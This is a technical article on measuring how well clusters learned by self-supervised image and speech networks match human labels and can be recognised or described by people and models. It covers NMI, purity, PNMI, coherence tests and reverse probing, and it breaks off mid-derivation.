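Duplicate prototypes can mislead anyone who studies prototypes one at a time. DINO has about 66 prototypes for every unique one. If an image perfectly matches a group of 66 identical prototypes, each receives a probability of only about 1.5%, which looks like a weak response. Removing one of them would have almost no effect, even if the group mattered a great deal. A random sample of prototypes would also draw repeatedly from the largest groups.

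Merging duplicate prototypes and adding up their probabilities solves these problems, but the number of clusters then depends on the merging threshold. CAPI keeps nearly all its prototypes at a threshold of 0.025 and only about 38% at 0.5. A distinct prototype may also go unused, since it can point in a direction where there are few images. A claim about how many clusters a network has learned should therefore give the threshold and the number of images in each cluster.

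DeepCluster's centroids are averages of different images, so they are less likely to coincide. Several pseudo-labels can still stand for one group of similar images, because k-means may split a large group among several clusters. The program also does this by design when it repairs empty clusters.

A description of a DeepCluster cluster also needs to include the epoch, because "cluster 417 contains beagles" is true or false only of a particular clustering, such as the one before epoch 300. To find out whether the group persists, researchers could look in the next clustering for the cluster with the greatest overlap, measured as the number of images in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. If a cluster of 130 images keeps 100 and replaces the other 30, the overlap is 100/160, or about 0.63. Researchers would have to choose how much overlap counts as the same cluster,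 and following it for hundreds of epochs would require many such matches.

Some groups would probably do better on this test than others. A group that k-means finds repeatedly from different starting points is a better candidate for a concept than one that appears in a single epoch. Stability alone would not show that a group is a concept, since drawings scanned on one make of scanner could form as stable a cluster as the beagles.

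## How closely clusters match existing human labels

Researchers can compare DeepCluster's clusters with ImageNet's human labels. The comparison takes little effort and covers every cluster, but a poor match is ambiguous. K-means may have grouped unrelated images, or it may have grouped images by a shared feature that the labels don't capture.

### Scoring a whole clustering

NMI compares two groupings, $A$ and $B$, of the same images. It starts from entropy, $H(A) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of images in group $i$. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the group of a random image. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the part of this uncertainty that disappears once we know the image's group in $B$. Caron and colleagues define

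$$\mathrm{NMI}(A;B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}.$$

By this score, DeepCluster's clusters match ImageNet's labels more closely as training goes on. Accuracy on a PASCAL VOC classification test also rises, then levels off after about 400 epochs. Caron and colleagues conclude that the features gradually capture information about object classes.

The trend is easier to interpret than the score. Suppose k-means split each of the 1,000 classes into ten equal clusters and never mixed two classes. The NMI would be only $\sqrt{\log 1{,}000 / \log 10{,}000}$, or about 0.87, because an image's class would not determine which of the ten clusters it belonged to.

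Small clusters have the opposite effect, since they raise NMI by chance. Adjusted NMI corrects for this by subtracting $\mathbb{E}[I]$, the mutual information expected between random groupings with the same group sizes:

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{\mathrm{adj}}(A;B) = \frac{I(A;B) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)} - \mathbb{E}[I]}.$$

Some versions use a different average of the two entropies. Unrelated groupings score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

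The correction matters a lot for SeLa, which gives every label to the same number of images. Asano and colleagues trained AlexNet with different numbers of clusters and compared the results with the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Clusters | NMI | Adjusted NMI | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 12.2% | 42.1% |
| 3,000 | 59.1% | 9.8% | 44.7% |
| 5,000 | 66.2% | 7.4% | 43.9% |
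| 10,000 | 66.4% | 4.7% | 43.8% |

A random grouping into 1,000 clusters of 50 images each would have an NMI of about 0.44. SeLa's score of 0.505 is about 12% of the way from this baseline to a perfect match, or (0.505 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44). A random grouping into 10,000 clusters of five images each would score about 0.66, so the high raw score in the last row is almost entirely due to chance.

Clusters can match the labels closely without producing the most useful features. The version with the best adjusted NMI had the lowest probe accuracy. DeepCluster also did best with far more clusters than classes, and Caron and colleagues suggest that some over-segmentation, which means splitting the images more finely than the labels do, is beneficial.

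### Scoring a single cluster

NMI gives one number for the whole clustering, whereas purity describes individual clusters. Caron and colleagues count a cluster as pure if more than 70% of its images belong to one category. They apply this rule at several levels of ImageNet's hierarchy, in which "beagle" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A cluster split evenly between beagles and foxhounds is therefore impure at the level of breeds but pure at the level of "dog".

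The share of each category's images that belonged to a pure cluster varied widely and was highest for animals and plants. This may partly reflect how broad the categories are, since a cluster can mix many species and still contain only animals.

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, define purity by entropy instead. If $H(c)$ is the entropy of the ImageNet labels within cluster $c$, then

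$$\Pi(c) = 1 - \frac{H(c)}{\log K},$$

where $K = 1{,}000$ is the number of ImageNet classes, whatever the number of clusters. For an even split between two classes, this gives 1 − log 2/log 1,000, or 0.90. The table applies both definitions to some invented clusters.

| Contents of the cluster | Entropy purity | Over 70% in one class? |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 1.00 | Yes |
| Two classes, evenly split | 0.90 | No |
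| Ten classes, evenly split | 0.67 | No |
| 71% one class, the rest spread evenly over 290 others | 0.67 | Yes |

The 70% rule depends only on the largest class's share of the cluster, while entropy also depends on how the remaining images are spread across the other classes. Calling a cluster "pure" therefore means little without a definition of purity.

Entropy purity also depends on cluster size, because a small cluster cannot contain many classes. A random set of 430 ImageNet photographs, the average cluster size when there are 3,000 clusters, would score about 0.16. A random set of 130, the average cluster size in DeepCluster, would score about 0.31. The least pure clusters that Laina and colleagues found scored about 0.3. That is better than chance for a cluster of average size in their study, but no better than chance for one of average size in DeepCluster.

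Asano and colleagues tracked the label entropy of SeLa's clusters during training. It started at around 6, roughly what random labels would give, and ended at an average of about 4.2. That is as mixed as an even split between 66 classes, and corresponds to a purity of 0.39. The most uniform clusters had an entropy of 0.07, so nearly all their images shared one label.

### Two methods compared with ImageNet and each other

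Laina and colleagues compared SeLa with MoCo, a contrastive method that produces features but no clusters. They ran k-means on MoCo's features to get 3,000 clusters, the same number as SeLa, and also tried 1,000. Besides NMI, they calculated the adjusted Rand index, which measures how much two groupings agree on which pairs of images belong together, again corrected for chance. All scores are out of 100.

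| Groupings compared | NMI | Adjusted NMI | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa and ImageNet | 49.6 | 40.7 | 8.3 |
| MoCo (3,000 clusters) and ImageNet | 46.4 | 37.3 | 5.3 |
| SeLa and MoCo (3,000 clusters) | 58.0 | 44.0 | 9.3 |
| MoCo (1,000 clusters) and ImageNet | 43.4 | 39.5 | 6.0 |
| SeLa and MoCo (1,000 clusters) | 54.2 | 46.4 | 6.8 |

SeLa and MoCo match each other better than either matches ImageNet by adjusted NMI, although they train quite differently. This could be partly because both have 3,000 clusters and so divide the images equally finely. The fairest test compares SeLa with the smaller MoCo clustering and the ImageNet classes, which both have 1,000 groups. SeLa's adjusted NMI is still higher with MoCo (46.4) than with ImageNet (40.7), but its adjusted Rand index is higher with ImageNet (8.3) than with MoCo (6.8). The Rand index gives more weight to large groups,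 because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. So whether the methods resemble each other more than they resemble ImageNet depends on the score, though Laina and colleagues also found pairs of clusters, one from each method, that looked alike.

Even adjusted scores are hard to compare across papers. Asano and colleagues report an adjusted NMI of 26.4% for a ResNet-50 trained with ten SeLa clusterings at once. Laina and colleagues got 40.7% for the published version of that model, but they used the training images instead of the much smaller validation set.

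### What a low score can mean

Some clusters match no label because their images have little in common. Laina and colleagues found that clusters of very low purity often consisted of blurry or grainy photographs. The best description they could suggest for one was "motion blur in dynamic scene".

Other clusters divide the images more finely than the labels do. One SeLa cluster contains portraits of snow leopards, and another contains images of the whole animal. SeLa also separates beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, while ImageNet has a single volleyball class. Such splits lower NMI but leave purity high, so a researcher can recognise them by comparing the two scores.

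A third kind of cluster contains images that share a visible feature but have different labels. One SeLa cluster contains photographs of babies, but ImageNet has no class for babies, and the cluster's most common label is "bassinet". Other clusters seem to group images of felt-like material or black circles. Both SeLa and MoCo tend to group dogs by fur, pose and surroundings, and often fail to separate ImageNet's many dog breeds. These clusters have low purity, as do clusters of unrelated images, so researchers can't distinguish the two with any score based on ImageNet labels. They have to look at the images or test whether other people can recognise what the images share.

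Asano and colleagues point out that the same images can be grouped equally well in many ways, for example by colour, size or viewpoint. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict ten different clusterings at once, and its linear-probe accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.5%. If the ten clusterings capture different properties, no single set of labels could match them all closely.

The clustering algorithm can also lower the match with human labels, even when the features are good. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) found that SeLa's requirement that clusters be equal in size weakens its labels, and that k-means produces better clusters from the same network's features. It also found that SCAN, which learns its clusters on top of existing features, produces better labels than k-means does.

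### Checking speech clusters against phones

Speech offers a cleaner test. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) drew on DeepCluster to train a network on recorded speech. HuBERT divides audio into 20-millisecond frames and assigns each frame a k-means cluster number. It then hides stretches of the recording, and the network learns to predict the hidden frames' cluster numbers from the surrounding sound.

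HuBERT's first clusters come from MFCCs, standard numbers that describe the frequencies in a short piece of sound. After a full training run, k-means groups the network's features into new clusters, and a second network trains on those cluster labels. Unlike DeepCluster's labels, HuBERT's stay fixed for hundreds of thousands of weight updates.

Hsu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to label each frame with its phone (an individual speech sound, such as the "b" in "bag"), then measured how well the clusters matched these labels in two ways. Phone purity is the share of frames that would be labelled correctly if every cluster stood for its most common phone. Cluster purity is the share of a phone's frames that fall in its most common cluster, averaged over all frames. When they increased the number of MFCC clusters from 100 to 500, phone purity rose slightly, from 0.335 to 0.356, while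 cluster purity fell from 0.099 to 0.031 because the additional clusters mostly split each phone's frames into smaller groups.

Their main score is phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI). If $y$ is the phone and $z$ the cluster, then

$$\mathrm{PNMI} = \frac{I(y;z)}{H(y)} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid z)}{H(y)},$$

which is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the cluster is known. Ordinary NMI penalises a clustering for splitting one phone among several clusters, but PNMI does not. The next table shows PNMI for several sets of training labels, along with the percentage of words that the resulting network got wrong after further training on ten hours of transcribed speech.

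| Source of the labels | Number of labels | PNMI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 100 | 0.243 | 17.9% |
| MFCCs | 500 | 0.276 | 18.4% |
| Features of the first network | 500 | 0.637 | 11.9% |
| Features of the second network | 500 | 0.704 | 10.8% |
| Supervised speech recogniser | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.4% |

The clusters of learned features match phones far better than the MFCC clusters do, and networks trained on the learned-feature clusters make fewer errors. Chance explains little of the closer match, since three of the clusterings have the same number of clusters. K-means was also stable, with a standard deviation in PNMI of at most 0.012 over ten runs with the same settings.

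*An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) clustered the features of WavLM, another speech network, and found that individual clusters specialise in particular phonemes, the categories of sound that distinguish words in a language. With more clusters, each phoneme mapped to a more specific set of them instead of scattering among unrelated ones. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports that some finer groups also match a category linguists already recognise, because allophones, the different pronunciations of one phoneme, form subclusters within it.

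The match is weaker in languages absent from a network's training data. Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoPhon*, tested HuBERT networks on twelve such languages. With 256 clusters, average PNMI was between 0.47 and 0.51, and it rose to between 0.51 and 0.58 after further training on ten hours of untranscribed speech in the language. SpidR, a newer network, reached about 0.65.

Poli and colleagues also tested whether each phoneme could have its own cluster. They first let several of the 256 clusters stand for the same phoneme, and the best SpidR network had a phone error rate of 62% on the six test languages. When they allowed only one cluster per phoneme, plus one for silence, its error rate was 137%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra phones count as errors. Speech clusters therefore carry much information about phonemes but do not match them one to one.

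*Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) reports a much higher PNMI, 0.84, for Mimi, a program that compresses speech into several streams of codes. The figure is for the first stream, which was trained to imitate WavLM. The test covered only two sentences, the first with 58 recordings of 42 frames each, or about 2,400 frames. The figure is probably too high, because PNMI has no correction for chance and a code that occurs only once counts as a perfect match.

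### Why phones make an easier check

Languages have few phonemes compared with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The twelve languages in DiscoPhon have between 27 and 42 each. An hour of speech contains 180,000 frames, so even a short recording gives thousands of frames for most phonemes. Chance matches therefore matter much less than in the SeLa comparison.

The phoneme inventory also covers nearly everything in the recording. Each frame belongs to a phoneme or to silence, whereas ImageNet gives a photograph of a baby, a bassinet and a blanket a label for only one of them. Linguists broadly agree on the inventory too, although Poli and colleagues note that even linguists find it hard to settle exactly how many phonemes a language has.

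But phones are only one way of describing speech, and clusters that match them well can still leave out other information. Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, studied Mandarin and Yorùbá, in which the pitch of a vowel can change the meaning of a word. They trained simple classifiers to identify vowels and tones, either from the features of HuBERT-based networks or from the centroids of 500 k-means clusters. The scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

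| Language | Vowel, from features | Vowel, from clusters | Tone, from features | Tone, from clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Yorùbá | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The networks represent tone well, but k-means loses much of the information about it. Osakuade and King attribute the loss to vowels, which differ more than tones do in the feature space and so largely determine which centroid is nearest. Even with 10,000 clusters, some information about tone was lost.

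They tested this explanation by clustering in two stages. They averaged the features over each vowel, sorted the averages into 50 clusters, and subtracted the nearest centroid from the original features. They then sorted what remained into 450 clusters. The total number of clusters was still 500, but the tone score rose to 0.79 for Mandarin and 0.83 for Yorùbá, as one would expect if vowel differences had been masking tone. DeepCluster's k-means could lose visual properties in the same way, and a comparison with ImageNet's object labels would not reveal the loss.

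## Whether people can recognise and describe a cluster

Scores based on ImageNet's labels cannot distinguish a cluster of felt-like material from a cluster of unrelated pictures, but a person can often do so at a glance. Researchers can show people the images and ask what they have in common, though anyone who looks for long enough will find something to say, even about unrelated pictures. Laina and colleagues also object that the answers are subjective, even when researchers average them over several people.

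People's confidence in their answers is not a very reliable guide either. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split the features of six vision transformers into simpler components, then asked people to describe what individual components respond to. People were most confident about the components of DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, yet different people's descriptions of the same component agreed least for that model.

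Laina and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a cluster from examples. If a person who has seen ten images from a cluster can pick out an eleventh, the images share something recognisable, even if the person can't name it.

### Coherence

Each test starts with ten random images from a cluster $\mathcal{X}_c$, which form the example set $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c$. The program then draws two more images, $x_0$ from the same cluster and $x_1$ from outside it, and a coin flip $z$ decides their order on the screen. A person $h$ looks at the examples and picks the candidate that fits them better. The coherence of the cluster is the share of tests that people get right:

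$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = \mathbb{E}\big[z = h(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\big].$$

People would score 50% by guessing, so the scores look more impressive than they are. If people recognise the right image in a share $q$ of the tests and guess in the rest, the coherence is $q + (1-q)/2$. A score of 72% then means they recognised the image in only 44% of the tests.

The difficulty depends on the image from outside the cluster. A random negative can come from any other cluster, so a person who has seen ten beagles may have to choose between a beagle and a teapot. A hard negative comes from the most similar cluster,

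$$c^* = \arg\min_{c' \neq c} \lvert \alpha(\mathcal{X}_c) - \alpha(\mathcal{X}_{c'}) \rvert,$$

where $\alpha$ is the average of the features of a cluster's images. Here the other candidate might be a foxhound.

Laina and colleagues divided the 3,000 SeLa clusters and 3,000 MoCo clusters into seven bands by purity and sampled ten clusters per method from each band. Every cluster had 20 tests with each kind of negative, and three people took each test, so each percentage below is based on 600 answers. Including the tests of descriptions, the study used about 12,000 different tests and 25,829 participants. As a check, the researchers also tested 20 ordinary ImageNet classes against random negatives, and people were right 99.0% of the time.

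| Purity | SeLa, random negatives | SeLa, hard negatives | MoCo, random negatives | MoCo, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 64.3% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

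With random negatives, SeLa's coherence rises from 71.8% in the lowest purity band to 94.2% in the next, and stays between 97% and 100% above that. A cluster with a purity of 0.5 is as mixed as an even split between 32 ImageNet classes, but people can still tell what belongs in it. A poor match with the labels is therefore weak evidence that a cluster has no recognisable content.

The results for the lowest band are less certain. Laina and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 68.0% to 75.4% for SeLa, but they calculate it as if the 600 answers were independent, although the answers concern only ten clusters. Another ten clusters might have scored quite differently, and a few unusual clusters could account for the 18-point gap between SeLa and MoCo.

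This band may also matter more than the table suggests, because the study sampled every band equally and the clusters may not be evenly spread across them. Asano and colleagues' figures for SeLa imply an average purity of about 0.39. If the clusters tested here were similar, a large share of them would fall in the lowest band.

### Neighbouring clusters

With hard negatives, SeLa's coherence is only 55% to 72%, and the people who took the same test often disagreed with each other. Their agreement in SeLa's lowest band was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

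Laina and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of clusters. Both methods divide the images into three times as many groups as ImageNet has classes, so the nearest cluster often shows the same thing. Some very pure clusters scored badly for this reason, even though their contents were easy to describe. Laina and colleagues conclude that hard negatives alone are not a good measure of coherence.

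That is fair for testing whether a cluster has recognisable content. But a network trained on cluster numbers also has to tell neighbouring clusters apart, and the cross-entropy loss penalises it for assigning a beagle to a foxhound cluster just as it does for assigning the beagle to a teapot cluster. People could recognise the coarse distinctions in SeLa's training task but mostly failed at the fine ones.

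The comparison with the network is somewhat unfair to people, though. They saw ten examples of one cluster and none from its neighbour, so they had to guess which differences mattered, whereas SeLa trained on about 430 images from each cluster. Laina and colleagues suggest also showing people examples from outside the cluster, but leave this to future work. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether people can't see the differences between neighbouring clusters or just find them hard to learn from ten images.

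SeLa's paired clusters of snow leopards and of volleyball players, mentioned earlier, show that some fine divisions are easy to see. A person who has noticed the close-up framing or the beach should find it simple to sort new photographs. But these pairs are illustrations, and the scores with hard negatives suggest that most neighbouring clusters differ less clearly.

### Replacing the examples with a description

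A cluster can be recognisable without being easy to put into words. To measure this separately, Laina and colleagues kept the same pairs of candidates but replaced the ten examples with a short written description $D_c$. The describability of the cluster is again the share of correct choices:

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c, D_c) = \mathbb{E}\big[z = h(D_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\big].$$

A low score can mean that the images in the cluster have nothing in common or that the description is bad. Comparing several descriptions of the same cluster helps to tell which, because the images stay the same. Each person could take only one test per cluster per day, so that they would learn about the cluster from the description rather than from earlier candidates.

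The next table gives the results for descriptions that people wrote and for ones that a program produced. All the tests used random negatives.

| Purity | SeLa, human | SeLa, automatic | MoCo, human | MoCo, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 84.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 95.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
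| 0.7–0.8 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

People usually do slightly worse with descriptions than with examples. This is true even of ImageNet's own classes, where people scored 95.6% with the class name and 99.0% with ten examples. Some of the names may have misled them, since the 20 classes included "admiral" and "monarch", which are both butterflies.

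In SeLa's lowest band the order is reversed, and people were right 84.2% of the time with a human description but only 71.8% with examples. Laina and colleagues explain that for some clusters a phrase such as "low quality photo" conveys more than a few pictures do. Someone who sees ten blurry photographs of different things will probably look for a common object and miss the blur.

The explanation is convincing for blurry photographs, but not for impure clusters in general. In MoCo's lowest band, examples gave 89.8% and human descriptions only 78.3%. Whether words or pictures work better seems to depend on what the clusters contain.

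### Writing the description automatically

Laina and colleagues needed a program to describe thousands of clusters. Captioning models in 2020 described one image at a time, so the researchers captioned every image in a cluster and chose the caption that best represented the cluster. They call this class-level captioning.

Let $a_c(s)$ be the average distance from a caption $s$ to the other captions of cluster $c$, and $b_c(s)$ its average distance to the captions of all other clusters. Among the captions of cluster $c$, the program picks

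$$D_c = \arg\min_{s} \big( a_c(s) - b_c(s) \big).$$

The distance between two captions comes from a language model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The first term favours a caption close to the others in its cluster, and the second favours one far from the captions of other clusters. Suppose "an animal" has an average distance of 0.2 from the captions inside the cluster and 0.4 from those outside, so its score is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If "a leopard in the snow" has distances of 0.3 and 0.8, it scores −0.5 and is chosen because its score is lower, although it is less typical of the cluster.

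The automatic descriptions did nearly as well as the human ones. Averaged over the seven bands, people's accuracy was 93.3% with automatic descriptions of SeLa's clusters and 94.9% with human ones. For MoCo's clusters, the averages were 93.9% and 94.3%. The automatic descriptions also reflected the differences between the two snow leopard clusters and between the two volleyball clusters.

The method fails on clusters whose images share an appearance but not an object. It described the felt-like cluster as a tennis ball and the cluster of black circles as a cup of coffee. Laina and colleagues trace this to the captioning model's training data, which rarely describe textures or patterns. The method can only choose among captions the model has already generated, so it cannot produce "felt" if none of them contains the word.

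It also gives many clusters the same description, which therefore can't help a person tell those clusters apart. The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions. Twenty-seven clusters were described as "biological species perched on a branch", 21 as "dogs playing in the grass", and 18 as "a dog in a dog".

### What an easy test can miss

A vague description can still score well against random images. Suppose that one photograph in eight shows a dog, and that a cluster of beagles has the description "a dog". In seven tests out of eight, the other image shows no dog and the choice is obvious. In the eighth, the person has to guess. The description scores about 94%, but it would score 50% if the other image always came from a cluster of foxhounds.

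Laina and colleagues did not test descriptions with hard negatives, but an automatic check they ran gives some idea of the problem. They entered each SeLa cluster's automatic description into an image search engine and had the trained network assign ten of the results to clusters. When an image found for one cluster was compared with an image found for another, the network gave the first image the higher probability of belonging to the first cluster 91.2% of the time. But among all 3,000 clusters, the network ranked the right one first for only 7.9% of the images and in the top five for 20.3%.

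These figures are far above chance, which is 0.03% for the first choice. Pictures from the web differ from ImageNet photographs, so the captions do not explain every error. Still, most of the descriptions evidently identify a group of similar clusters rather than a single one. For the clusters that people had tested, human descriptions led to the right first choice 18.4% of the time and automatic ones 12.6%. This difference had barely shown up in the two-way test with people.

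Two-way tests can also have a baseline above 50%. In a related test by Colin and colleagues, people saw images that strongly activated part of a network and images that barely activated it, then chose between two new images. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, people were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could rule out a candidate that resembled the weakly activating images. Laina and colleagues showed no examples from outside the cluster, so people couldn't rule out candidates this way, but the researchers ran no control with uninformative examples.

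*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) used a different control, an untrained network. People saw a group of 24 images and chose which of two other groups of 24 matched it. The groups contained the images that activated one channel of a network most or least. Running the same test on the untrained network gives a baseline for how much people recognise in groups formed without learning. This baseline would be useful for clusters too, because even random filters group some similar photographs together.

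People may recognise a cluster by different features from those the network used to form it. The cluster of scanned drawings described earlier would probably score well on both coherence and describability, even if the network had grouped the images by traces left by the scanner.

### Descriptions from newer models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can now write a new description instead of choosing an existing caption. *Text-Guided Image Clustering* (2024) still described clusters by the most frequent keywords in their captions. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) had a model describe ten images from a class in detail, then used a language model to merge the ten descriptions. The merged description can combine details from several images, which class-level captioning could not do.

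*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) added a check against the whole set. The program generates a question about ten random images, such as what colours appear in the desert, and turns the answers into a hypothesis. A second model then tests the hypothesis on every image, and the program keeps it only if at least 80% of the images support it. If the program rejects "golden yellow", it can fall back on the more general "warm colour". For a cluster whose images have little in common, a rule like this should produce a vague description, which is better than a specific one that fits only a few images.

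Other methods describe how one set of images differs from another, which is closer to telling neighbouring clusters apart. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced this task and a method for it, VisDiff. VisDiff captions the images, has a language model propose differences, and ranks the proposals by how well they separate the two sets.

Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, updated the method with newer models. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model looks at 20 images from each set and proposes ten differences. Another model then measures the similarity $R(x, D)$ between every image $x$ and each proposed description $D$. The score of a description is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which, leaving ties aside, equals

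$$P\big(R(x_0, D) > R(x_1, D)\big),$$

where $x_0$ is a random image from the first set and $x_1$ a random image from the second. This is the describability test of Laina and colleagues with a model in place of the person. If the second set were the nearest cluster, every comparison would use a hard negative.

Truetsch and colleagues tested the method on pairs of image sets with known differences. The top-ranked description was right for 73% of pairs from the web, counting partial matches as half. On pairs from driving datasets, the figure was 56% or 64%, depending on how the researchers selected the images. Some of these differences, such as a parked car versus a stopped car with the driver inside, are hard even for people to identify.

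Accuracy held steady when at least half of the images in the sets belonged to the original pair, and fell quickly when fewer did. This matters for impure clusters, where a shared property may appear in only some of the images.

A true description can also be nearly useless for sorting images. When Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, they used annotations and outside statistics to confirm all eight top-ranked differences. Yet several had an AUROC below 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. For example, Singapore had more construction workers, but they were a minority of pedestrians in both cities.

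In another experiment, Truetsch and colleagues shuffled the two sets together so that no real difference remained. A simpler version of the method, in which one model proposes and ranks the differences in a single step, still produced the original description for 35% of pairs. The model had apparently detected the two kinds of image in the mixture and described them as a difference between the sets. A fluent description of a cluster is therefore no evidence that the cluster is distinctive.

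### Choosing images for comparison

The comparison images given to a model affect how specific its descriptions are. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, described parts of networks using images that activate them strongly. They paired each image with a similar one that had below-average activation, much like a hard negative. They asked a model for three labels for each of 200 parts. Given both kinds of image, the model produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when given only the strongly activating images.

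The comparison can expose a misleading label. One network component responded to photographs that nearly all contained spiders, and existing methods named it after spiders. Comparing these photographs with similar ones of insects and spiders without webs led to the label "spider web", which activated the component much more strongly. But the method Bouanani and colleagues use to choose among labels can also discount too much. In one case it compared elephants with other animals from the same habitat, discounted everything to do with animals, and produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant.

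Asking for visual terms might help with clusters such as the felt-like one. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used captions of the 15 images that activated a monkey's neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. It instructed Gemini 3.0 Pro to prefer a phrase such as "a glossy, dark spherical form" to "an eye". This avoids naming an object when the neuron may respond only to its shape. However, the least activating images may have little in common with the most activating ones, which would make them more like random negatives than hard ones.

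### How researchers tested the newer descriptions

These methods produce better descriptions than the 2020 program, but researchers mostly did not test them by having people sort images. Riccio and colleagues showed 198 people a description beside 16 images and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 3.76, compared with 1.43 for deliberately wrong descriptions. People therefore found the descriptions reasonable, but an accurate description can still be too general, as "a dog" would be for a cluster of beagles. They checked the level of detail separately by feeding their results into VisDiff. On its hardest pairs, the share of correct top-ranked differences rose from 61% to 66%.

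Truetsch and colleagues had a language model judge whether each proposed difference meant the same as the known answer. The model's score matched a human annotator's for 80.3% of more than 1,000 proposals. This method requires a known answer, which k-means clusters do not have. *Text-Guided Image Clustering* had known answers, but its automatic scoring still did not count "ping pong" as a match for "TableTennis".

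In one test that needed no known answer, Bouanani and colleagues generated new images from each label and measured how strongly the network responded to them, much as Laina and colleagues had done with image search. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, come closer to measuring describability. A language model writes an explanation from five images that strongly activate a component of a network. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the activation in each part of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. As in the 2020 study, the explanation is tested on images that were not used to write it, but the five random images make the test fairly easy, and the model receives captions instead of the images themselves.

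A larger study also asked people for their opinions. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 groupings of object photographs from each of 162 networks and measured how consistently each grouping reappeared in the other networks. For 1,059 of the groupings, people looked at the 64 most typical images and said whether the images shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. People chose "neither" for 78% of the groupings most specific to one network, but only 4% of those that recurred most.

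This fits the finding that SeLa and MoCo, though trained differently, produce some clusters that look alike and that people can recognise. It also suggests using recurrence to choose which clusters to describe first, since a program can measure it without human raters. However, the median rater agreed with the majority on about two-thirds of the groupings, so the individual judgements are rather noisy.

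The 2020 test could be repeated on DeepCluster with better descriptions and harder comparisons. Facebook has published a list of the images in every cluster from the last epoch, and the released network's features can be used to find each cluster's nearest neighbour. A vision-language model could describe how the two clusters differ, and people could then look at one image from each and use the description to choose between them. With 20 tests per cluster and three people per test, 200 randomly chosen clusters would require 12,000 answers, about a third as many as Laina and colleagues collected.

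## Explaining clusters by combinations of attributes

Many descriptions of clusters combine several properties, as "beach volleyball" combines a sport with a setting. An ordinary linear probe tests one property at a time, so it could find both "volleyball" and "beach" in a network's features without showing whether any cluster contains the combination. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) reversed the probe in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. Their reverse probe takes a full list of an image's attributes, such as "volleyball", "person" and "sand", and predicts the image's cluster.

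The reversal also gives a single score for a network. Averaging the accuracies of many ordinary probes would not account for some attributes being much harder to predict than others. Training a separate probe for each combination is impractical because most combinations are too rare.

### From predictions to information

Let $c$ be the number of an image's cluster and $y$ its list of attributes. The attributes explain the clusters well if the mutual information between the two is high:

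$$I(c;y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y).$$

We can compute the entropy $H(c)$ from the cluster sizes. The other term, the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once we know the attributes, depends on the true probabilities $p(c \mid y)$. We can't get these by counting, because few images share exactly the same list of attributes.

The probe supplies its own estimate, $q(c \mid y)$. Its cross-entropy loss is

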